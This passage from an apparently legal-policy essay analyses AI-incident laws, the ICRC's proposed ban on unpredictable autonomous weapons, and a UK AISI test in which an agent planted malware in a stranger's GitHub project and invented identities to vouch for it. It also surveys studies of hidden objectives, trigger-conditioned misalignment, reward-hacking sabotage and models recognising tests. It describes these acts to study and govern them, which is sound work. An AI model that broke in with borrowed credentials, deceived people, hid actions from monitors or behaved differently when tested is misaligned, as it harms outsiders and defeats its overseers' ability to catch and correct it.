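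According to the Act's preamble, it may not be possible to presume that a company intended to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. It adds that the company need not have intended the significant harm. More importantly, Article 5 covers only a short list of practices. It bans certain kinds of manipulation whatever their purpose, but that ban does not cover an agent that breaks into a server without manipulating anyone.

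### Red lines

Stuart Russell would ban a wider set of behaviours. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that AI systems should be forbidden to copy themselves or break into other computers, and that companies should have to withdraw systems that defame real people or help terrorists build biological weapons. He chose specific acts because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a safe AI system, whereas most people can agree that a system should not hack into other machines. He calls such limits red lines, and thinks a good one should be precise enough for software to detect a breach.

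Russell would make developers show beforehand that their systems will not cross the lines. The obvious objection is that nobody can prove this about a large language model, so the rule would ban them all. Russell accepts that developers may be unable to comply at present but doesn't think this excuses them, since regulators would not license a nuclear power station whose designers could not explain why it was safe. His position is consistent, but it makes the choice of lines very important. Chatbots have often invented damaging claims about real people, so a strict rule against defamation would have taken all the leading ones off the market.

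The Global Call for AI Red Lines, announced at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The call leaves the exact list of limits to governments. Its organisers' examples include bans on uses, such as giving an AI control of nuclear weapons, and on behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. Governments now look very unlikely to meet the deadline.

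Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. A model could therefore be illegal even if it had never resisted a shutdown. Companies could face forced dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Australia is considering a narrower crime, which a company would commit by failing to prevent a specified harm.

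### A borrowed password

The definitions differ most over minor events. Suppose an accountant asks an agent built on a frontier model to finish an expense report. The agent cannot open one folder of receipts, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in an old file and completes the report correctly. The accountant could have got access by asking, and nobody loses anything. A week later the developer notices the episode in its logs.

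| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, SB 315, RAISE Act | No | Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not deceive its developer |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, on paper | The agent exceeded its intended scope, but a single event has no consequences |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | It obtained unauthorised access, so the developer must report it in 7 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | The accountant set the goal, and only the means were unauthorised |
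| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | It does not define loss of control |
| EU code | No | There was no serious harm |
| SB 3261 | No | It involved neither a child nor a catastrophe |
| Rhode Island bill | No | A human might have committed a crime, but no outsider was injured |
| Article 5 | No | The agent manipulated nobody |
| Russell's line on break-ins | Arguably | The agent entered a system without permission |

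Several answers would change if the agent had also deleted the log entry to keep its developer from noticing. It would then have hidden an action from a monitoring system, which is a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act whatever the damage. The Secretary could in theory order a response even though the incident involved only an expense report, but the response would have to be proportionate. California's deception category would also become relevant. The developer would have to decide whether a model that conceals its handling of some receipts shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that.

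### Too vague, too broad or too narrow

"Loss of control" is a vague basis for a fine of $1 million a day. A model that ignores a stop command for two seconds has, in a sense, escaped control. The AI Kill Switch Act's reference to a model's "goal" is also hard to apply, because engineers can't determine what a model is trying to do by inspecting it. American courts can strike down a penal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so they might strike down a criminal ban that used these terms.

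Vagueness matters less in a reporting rule than in a criminal prohibition, because reporting a doubtful case only takes a company some time, while being convicted in one is an injustice. Regulators can also add examples later, and Moran's bill requires the Commerce Department to describe each reportable category clearly. In its commentary, the Canary Institute asks the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act to define loss of control in the bill itself, so that an escape from a test environment certainly counts. That seems better than leaving the definition to regulators, since loss of control is the Act's central term.

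Overbreadth is the more practical worry. To take invented figures, if a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and one in ten thousand involves something like the borrowed password, the AI Incident Reporting Act could require a thousand reports a day. Commerce Department staff would soon stop reading them. The bill requires the department to minimise duplication and undue burden, so it could reduce the problem by accepting a regular count of routine cases and full reports only of serious ones. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is broader still. It would cover a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500, because that is contrary to its instructions. Such breadth does little damage in a bill that uses the definition only to plan tests, but it would be absurd in one that punished the developer.

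California avoided this problem by requiring injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, but its law may therefore miss the events that most worry people. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents' conduct amounted to deceiving the company and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The threshold of 10^26 calculations also excludes capable models that took less computing power to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The Canary Institute's commentary proposes reversing this rule.

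The same commentary raises an objection that better drafting would not remove. If developers must report every escape, they have a reason to train the model not to try. That training could unintentionally teach the model to try only when nobody is watching, which would also reduce the number of reports. A law can list deception as a separate incident, as most of these do, but someone still has to catch the model deceiving.

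## Autonomous weapons: a proposed ban on unpredictability

The bills on frontier models list particular kinds of bad behaviour, so their drafters had to think of each one in advance. On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed a rule for weapons that needs no such list. It recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". A weapon could fall under this ban before it had harmed anyone, because nobody could predict its effects well enough.

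The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of tank, and strikes if they match. The person who activates it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The definition doesn't require AI, so it also covers landmines and some of the guns that warships use against incoming missiles.

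The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and limits on the rest. In a later paper, the ICRC (2026) stressed that it was trying to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons.

### The argument from existing law

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) derives the proposed ban on unpredictability from two older prohibitions. States may not use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that in normal use nobody can direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. States also may not carry out indiscriminate attacks, which can happen even with a lawful weapon if someone uses it in the wrong place.

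A commander has to know what will set a weapon off in order to direct it at a military target. The ICRC argues that using a weapon without being able to know this is "tantamount to blind firing". It is particularly worried about models that are too opaque for their users to understand and models that go on learning after an attack has begun. It also mentions swarms, whose behaviour can be emergent. Predictions about a complex swarm have to rest on probabilities, and the ICRC concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

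That conclusion seems too hasty, because gunners also rely on probabilities. An artillery shell lands somewhere within a known scatter, and the law accepts this if the scatter is small enough for the target. A swarm with equally well-measured errors would be no worse in principle. The better argument is that a swarm's errors are much harder to measure, since they depend on what the enemy and others nearby do.

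The word "explained" makes the proposal stricter than a ban on unpredictability alone. An image classifier might recognise tanks correctly in 9,999 tests out of 10,000 without anyone being able to explain how. The ICRC wants an explanation so that lawyers can assess the weapon beforehand and check afterwards whether an attack was lawful. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow is a good reason to agree, because explaining how such a classifier works can reveal that kind of mistake before anyone relies on the classifier in new surroundings.

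### What the commander can know beforehand

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a human necessarily makes a judgment. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes such as refugees arriving on a road that was empty in the morning.

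Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to circle over a valley and destroy enemy troop carriers. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if civilian lorries in the valley could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. It would say the same if the commander had no idea what else might trigger one, so failing to find out wouldn't exempt the commander from the rule.

Negligence law treats ignorance differently from the ICRC's rule. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the judges asked, after a boy had been burned, whether anyone could have expected that type of injury. If nobody could have, he would have lost his case. Under the ICRC's rule, a commander could be at fault for launching the drones because nobody could have predicted what they would treat as a troop carrier.

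The outcome of the attack doesn't determine whether the commander broke the rule either. A commander who launches drones without knowing what they will strike has broken it even if they happen to hit only troop carriers. If a thoroughly tested drone hits a bus because of a freak fault, the attack may still have been lawful.

Breaking the rule would not automatically make the commander a criminal. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who only hoped that the harm would not be excessive might not meet that test, much as OpenAI's staff probably lacked the intention that the hacking offences require. The ICRC's paper does not cover personal accountability.

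### How predictable is predictable enough?

The 2021 recommendation gives no figure for "sufficiently". States would first settle its meaning in the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous weapon, the reviewers would need to know what the target profile includes, how the sensors perform at night or in rain, and what happens when the enemy uses decoys or jams a signal. They cannot approve the weapon unless they can anticipate how it will work in its expected uses.

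The ICRC says a state must repeat the review whenever the way a weapon selects or strikes targets changes, including through machine learning. A weapon that learned during every mission would need a new review after every mission, and arguably during each one. The rule would push armies to freeze a model before deploying it.

A weakness of Article 36 reviews is that the state that wants the weapon also judges it, and seldom publishes the result. Several military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, are not parties to the Protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

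Reviewers also depend on tests. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a July 2026 draft that calls for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Testing has statistical limits in any field, and in war an opponent also tries to create conditions that the testers never thought of.

A commander can compensate for some of this uncertainty by limiting where and when the weapon operates and what it can target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drones mistake a civilian lorry for a troop carrier once in 200 encounters, and that ten lorries an hour use each open road in the valley.

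| Area and time | Civilian lorries encountered | Expected mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One road closed to civilians, two hours | 0 | 0 |
| One open road, two hours | 20 | 0.1 |
| Three open roads, 24 hours | 720 | 3.6 |

The drones are identical in all three cases. In the ICRC's view, the last attack is plainly indiscriminate. The second has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a mistaken strike, and the recommendation doesn't say whether that is low enough. The ICRC would largely avoid the question by restricting autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It would also restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is still a military object an hour after the weapon is activated, whereas a bus carrying soldiers becomes a civilian bus again when they get off.

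Earlier treaties took a similar approach. A 1907 convention on naval mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after their user lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which can detect a single target object and deactivate itself. The drafters were worried about indiscriminate effects, but they wrote rules that an inspector can check by examining the weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to include rules of this kind, because two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a weapon's effects are "sufficiently" predictable.

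Such limits sometimes fail. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, requiring fences, monitoring and a limited working life for some of them. Most governments decided that these rules did not do enough to protect civilians, and in 1997 they agreed to ban mines that explode when a person touches or comes near them.

### "Existing law is enough"

Russia opposes new prohibitions. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate said that existing law already applies in full and that he saw no convincing case for adding to it. He also thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

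In another UN transcript from that month, Türkiye accepted the experts' text only on the understanding that its references to human control and judgment create no standard beyond existing law. Türkiye also said that the text does not require constant human control over a weapon and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The ICRC's own argument leaves it somewhat open to this objection, because if a weapon with unpredictable effects is already unlawful, a treaty banning it may add nothing. The ICRC replies that governments draw different conclusions from the same general rules, so they need to agree on what those rules mean for autonomous weapons. Austria argued similarly in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Russia's position supports their case, since a state that accepts the rule against indiscriminate attacks but decides for itself how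 much control is enough could approve almost anything.

An autonomous weapon might well be more accurate than a frightened soldier, and so reduce harm as Russia argues, but nobody can know that without measuring its accuracy. A weapon whose accuracy has been measured well is also the kind most likely to pass the ICRC's test.

The complaint that the standard is unworkable is harder to dismiss. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) noted that it is not straightforward to identify which designs the rule against indiscriminate attacks prohibits. A treaty could include examples, but engineers would soon build something the examples didn't cover. A general standard and specific limits therefore seem more useful together than alone.

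### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. When the ICRC announced its position in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably take their cues from it. The ICRC's main idea reached the negotiating text in a weaker form. The July 2026 draft would have banned using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by" the law of war. This wording omits the need for an explanation, which the draft covered separately, and ties the standard to existing law.

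The group of experts adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September, though Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the text's safeguards depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. He also stated for the record that the text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. A manufacturer could not avoid the definition by saying it never meant the weapon to choose its own targets.

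*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries called in October for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Peru's ambassador proposed a slower timetable, ending in 2028.

The conference that had to decide ended on 21 November. It works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted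 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

Those states could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 landmine ban and the cluster munitions treaty. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

### Could the rule apply to civilian AI?

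Some civilian machines already have to meet similar requirements. The ICRC (2019) compared them with weapons and pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars are strict about predictability, human supervision and shutdown. But those machines have narrow jobs, and engineers can describe the conditions in which they will work.

A general-purpose agent differs from a weapon because its developer sells it without knowing whether a customer will use it to book gym classes or run a payroll, so a reviewer could not usefully list its normal uses. A law that banned every agent whose effects were not predictable enough across all those uses would probably ban all general-purpose agents. A ban that broad may be justified to keep unpredictable weapons out of wars, but it is hard to justify for an assistant whose typical mistake loses somebody a place in a gym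 class.

The limits on use would be easier to apply to AI agents. A company can restrict which accounts an agent may open, how much it may spend and how long it may run, much as a commander restricts where and for how long a weapon operates. If the gym's software had let Andrew's agent change only his own bookings, nobody would have needed to predict how it would go about the task. Someone would still have to set the limits, and that duty would suit the developer or deployer better than an ordinary customer, who lacks a commander's training and legal advisers.

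The full rule might also suit a few dangerous activities in which one organisation controls the conditions, such as OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026. The company chose the tasks, built the environment and could stop the agents at any time, so its position was fairly close to a commander's. A rule modelled on the ICRC's would have required OpenAI to show beforehand that it could anticipate and limit what its agents would do outside the test. After the warnings in May and June, it could hardly have shown that. A regulator would not have had to prove that anyone intended a break-in. OpenAI would have needed evidence that the test was safe, so it would have gained nothing by ignoring the warnings. The regulator would still have had to decide how much evidence was enough, and how far to trust a test in which the agents had behaved well.

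## The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5: what testing can find

How far to trust a test depends on what tests tend to miss. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that examines the most capable models, was measuring how well several models could hack. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software and invented people to vouch for it. AISI discovered this behaviour by accident, since it had set out only to measure the models' abilities.

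### The July test

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, asking an agent to solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI switched off the developers' hacking filters, as OpenAI had for its own tests that month. It also gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, which meant they did not have to escape from anything to get online.

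In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code, and decided to plant malware in a project there whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model opened an account through an anonymity network, submitted the code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. When an outside developer warned the maintainers that the code was malicious, the model created a second account to endorse it. The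 maintainers never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs its instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried it anyway in seven of ten such runs. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developer intends) needed this instruction. But agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had all the information they needed, so bad instructions don't fully explain the behaviour.

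### What a regulator could have known

If a regulator had been asked to approve Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic released it to invited customers, it could have read a pre-release evaluation by METR (2026), which gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the tasks were no longer hard enough. The evaluation also measured only ability. AISI had already written that whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is a much harder scientific question.

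Documents about the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, contained better clues. In April Anthropic called the risk of serious harm from that model's misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, notes that the final version still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake. But it failed a test of destructive actions only 0.8% of the time, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had tested early versions for sabotage of safety research, a different kind of misbehaviour. A regulator with all these documents would have seen a general risk and an improving trend, and would probably have approved the model.

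By 25 July, when the unsanctioned actions began, the type of harm was much easier to foresee, because four days earlier OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The method was still a surprise. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had never seen a model try this kind of social engineering on real people, in an incident or in its own evaluations. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". If the maintainers had suffered a loss and sued in negligence, their lawyers would have relied first on that admission.

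### Replaying the attack

A long run produces more text than a model can work with at once, so the model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used these summaries to rerun the attack safely. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from it, while a simulator with no internet access generated the outside world's responses. They also added up to 16 statements to the summary, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

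After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. After all 16 additions, it still continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. Several other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also continued in situations where they said, if asked, that doing so would harm somebody. An evaluator who only interviewed these models would have been reassured, as would the merchants who asked GPT-4 about collusion.

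Anthropic ran its own replays, and Bot Mutiny's summary of them suggests that timing matters. In replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum kept the model going. If so, a test made up of short, fresh tasks will miss some failures that occur in long ones.

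The replays also raise a problem for any rule that treats an agent's recorded reasoning as its state of mind. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying that the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task. They call this motivated reasoning, but accept that their evidence for its cause is indirect. A court applying the human-conduct test would have to choose between what looks like an honest mistake in the agent's reasoning and an admission of harm in its answer to a direct question.

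### Looking for behaviour nobody has predicted

How much an evaluation reveals depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out behaviour that a model does not show by default. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested whether an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Specialists then wrote new attacks for the same model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time. A developer that had stopped at the first figure would have reported it honestly but greatly understated how easily the agent could be hijacked.

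Human specialists are slow and expensive, so laboratories now use models to test other models. Järviniemi and colleagues used a version of Petri, a program Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model simulates the user and the computer systems, and adapts its responses to what the tested model does. An automated process generated 100 hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

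| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Once somebody had thought of the scenario, Mythos 5's behaviour was easy to find. At a rate of 60%, five runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time. The rates of zero are harder to interpret. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might carry out attacks where they are easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before they finished.

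Neither method shows how much evaluators overlook, since nobody knows what is left to find. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One such bias was a higher score for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. A regulator who can only use a model as a customer does has the same access as the fourth team. Later that year Anthropic gave AI investigators the same task. One working alone succeeded in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings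 of many raised this to 42%.

Evaluators can also search the records of what models have already done. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts from its hacking tests and found three intrusions by Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This review found nothing else as serious. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 of its old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such searches can find behaviour that no tester imagined, but only after it has happened, and the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months.

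### Insecure code and hostile answers

A small change in training produced the best-known case of behaviour that surprised even specialists. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect went away when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class, which means the flaws alone were not enough to cause it.

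Courts rarely get direct evidence of what experts expected before a discovery, but here there is some. Owain Evans, who led the team, said that before publication they had asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. A company that had caused the same effect in January 2025 could plausibly have said that nobody would have expected it, but that excuse has become steadily weaker since the paper appeared in February.

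*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, at rates of up to 40%. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples largely reversed it, so a developer that notices the problem needs little data to correct most of it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested training that was closer to ordinary practice. The researchers gave a model text about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage a piece of safety research, in 12% of attempts on one test.

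Two of the findings should worry anyone who relies on testing. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to write flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. That version also gave hostile answers to other questions, but only when the marker was present, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have seen a well-behaved model. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to correct their model's behaviour with standard safety training based on conversations. The model then did well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

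### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers use the model 100 million times, it could fail 30,000 times. To lower that limit to one expected failure, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, or three for each use.

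Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. That limit is too low, because the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to have similar results. If each scenario counts as one test, the limit is 3%. Mythos 5.1 failed once in 300 runs, but this difference is no real evidence that Opus 5.5 is safer. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble what customers will do, which nobody can guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

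Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small sample. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model would give the harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. A model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so a tester can calculate the chance of a particular answer without seeing the model give it. Most requests carry almost no risk, but a few carry much more. As the sample grows, the highest risk among its requests rises in a regular way, as in these invented figures.

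| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 requests and sees no harmful answer, but estimates that the riskiest of them would produce one 1 time in 10,000. If each tenfold increase in requests halves the number of zeros in that figure, the riskiest of 10,000 requests would produce a harmful answer 1 time in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 would do so 1 time in 10. The tester could therefore warn that 100,000 customer requests will probably include one that risky. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts like this on behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and the forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

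The method can show that a foreseen harm will be more common than it looks, which weakens a defence a company might use, that it ran a thousand tests and saw nothing. But it can't find an unforeseen harm, because the tester has to name the behaviour before estimating its probability. Probably nobody before July 2026 would have thought to calculate the chance that an agent would invent a colleague to pester a GitHub maintainer. The test requests must also resemble the real ones.

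### Models that recognise the test

All these figures mean less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Claude models recognised the test far more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the drop in attacks. AISI says it can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. Its caution seems right on the published evidence, because test recognition and behaviour changed at the same time.

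A model may also recognise tests more often than its writing shows. Anthropic now uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more than the company believes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which a regulator would need to know.

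A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly identified its tools' results as invented. A model that attacks a target it has identified as fake might leave a real one alone, but evaluators can't safely assume that it would. Mythos 5 called a real maintainer fictional, and OpenAI has found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of one model's ordinary internal work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model describes everything around it as unreal.

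### What "should have known" can require

Testing can prove that a behaviour exists but not that it is absent, so the law should treat the two results differently. A failed test more or less establishes that the developer could foresee that type of harm from then on, and that its competitors could too once the result was published. A clean result mainly shows how hard the developer looked. A "should have known" standard can sensibly require a reasonable search, but not that the developer find everything. A court would then have to ask what a reasonable search would have included and what it would have found.

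As of 2026, the research supports some fairly definite recommendations. A developer of agents should test for every kind of misbehaviour that others have publicly reported, using long tasks as well as short conversations. It should report how often the model recognised that it was being tested. It should test again after any further training, since a narrow change can have broad effects, and keep searching its records after release.

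The negligence formula can help determine how many tests a developer should run. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tests, which cost $300,000 if each costs $1. If customers will use the agent 100 million times, that failure would happen about 1,000 times, and at $1,000 of harm to a stranger each time, the total would be $1 million. Spending $300,000 to find the fault is then plainly reasonable. For a fault that would appear once in 100 million tasks and do $1,000 of damage, the tests would cost $300 million, and no court would call a developer careless for skipping them.

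This calculation fails when a very rare failure could be catastrophic, because the developer can't run enough tests even if the potential harm would justify them. The law would then have to require other measures, such as limits on what the agent can access. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. It now assumes that a capable model may try to exceed its remit and, according to Bot Mutiny, has committed to running such evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls.

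Product law is stricter, because the EU's state-of-the-art defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered. The defence would probably not cover Mythos 5's tendency to attack outsiders, since Petri had been available for nine months and a few runs of the right scenario would have exposed the tendency. A developer would reply that nobody had thought of the scenario. That argument has some merit for fake identities on GitHub, but less for attacks on outsiders in general, because OpenAI's agents had already carried out such attacks.

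Somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. If judges decide case by case, they will do so after an accident, when the missing test looks obvious. Developers know most about their models, but a company that sets its own standard may prefer not to look very hard. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are already supposed to guard against weak elicitation and against models that deceive their evaluators, but the code leaves much of the detail to them. A government institute seems the best candidate to set the standard. AISI has tested models from several companies, and such a body could publish a minimum set of tests and raise it as methods improve. Anthropic tested models from six companies in simulations in the summer of 2026, so there is no technical reason for developers to be the only ones evaluating their own models.

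The institute would need a legal right to inspect weights and training data, because the fourth auditing team did badly without that access. Courts should treat the institute's tests as a minimum, as they treat an industry's customary precautions, because its testing practice fell behind the models in July. The institute would also have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them often, since a developer can train a model to pass any test it has seen.

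## Chemical testing and Meta's research: when the law rewards not looking

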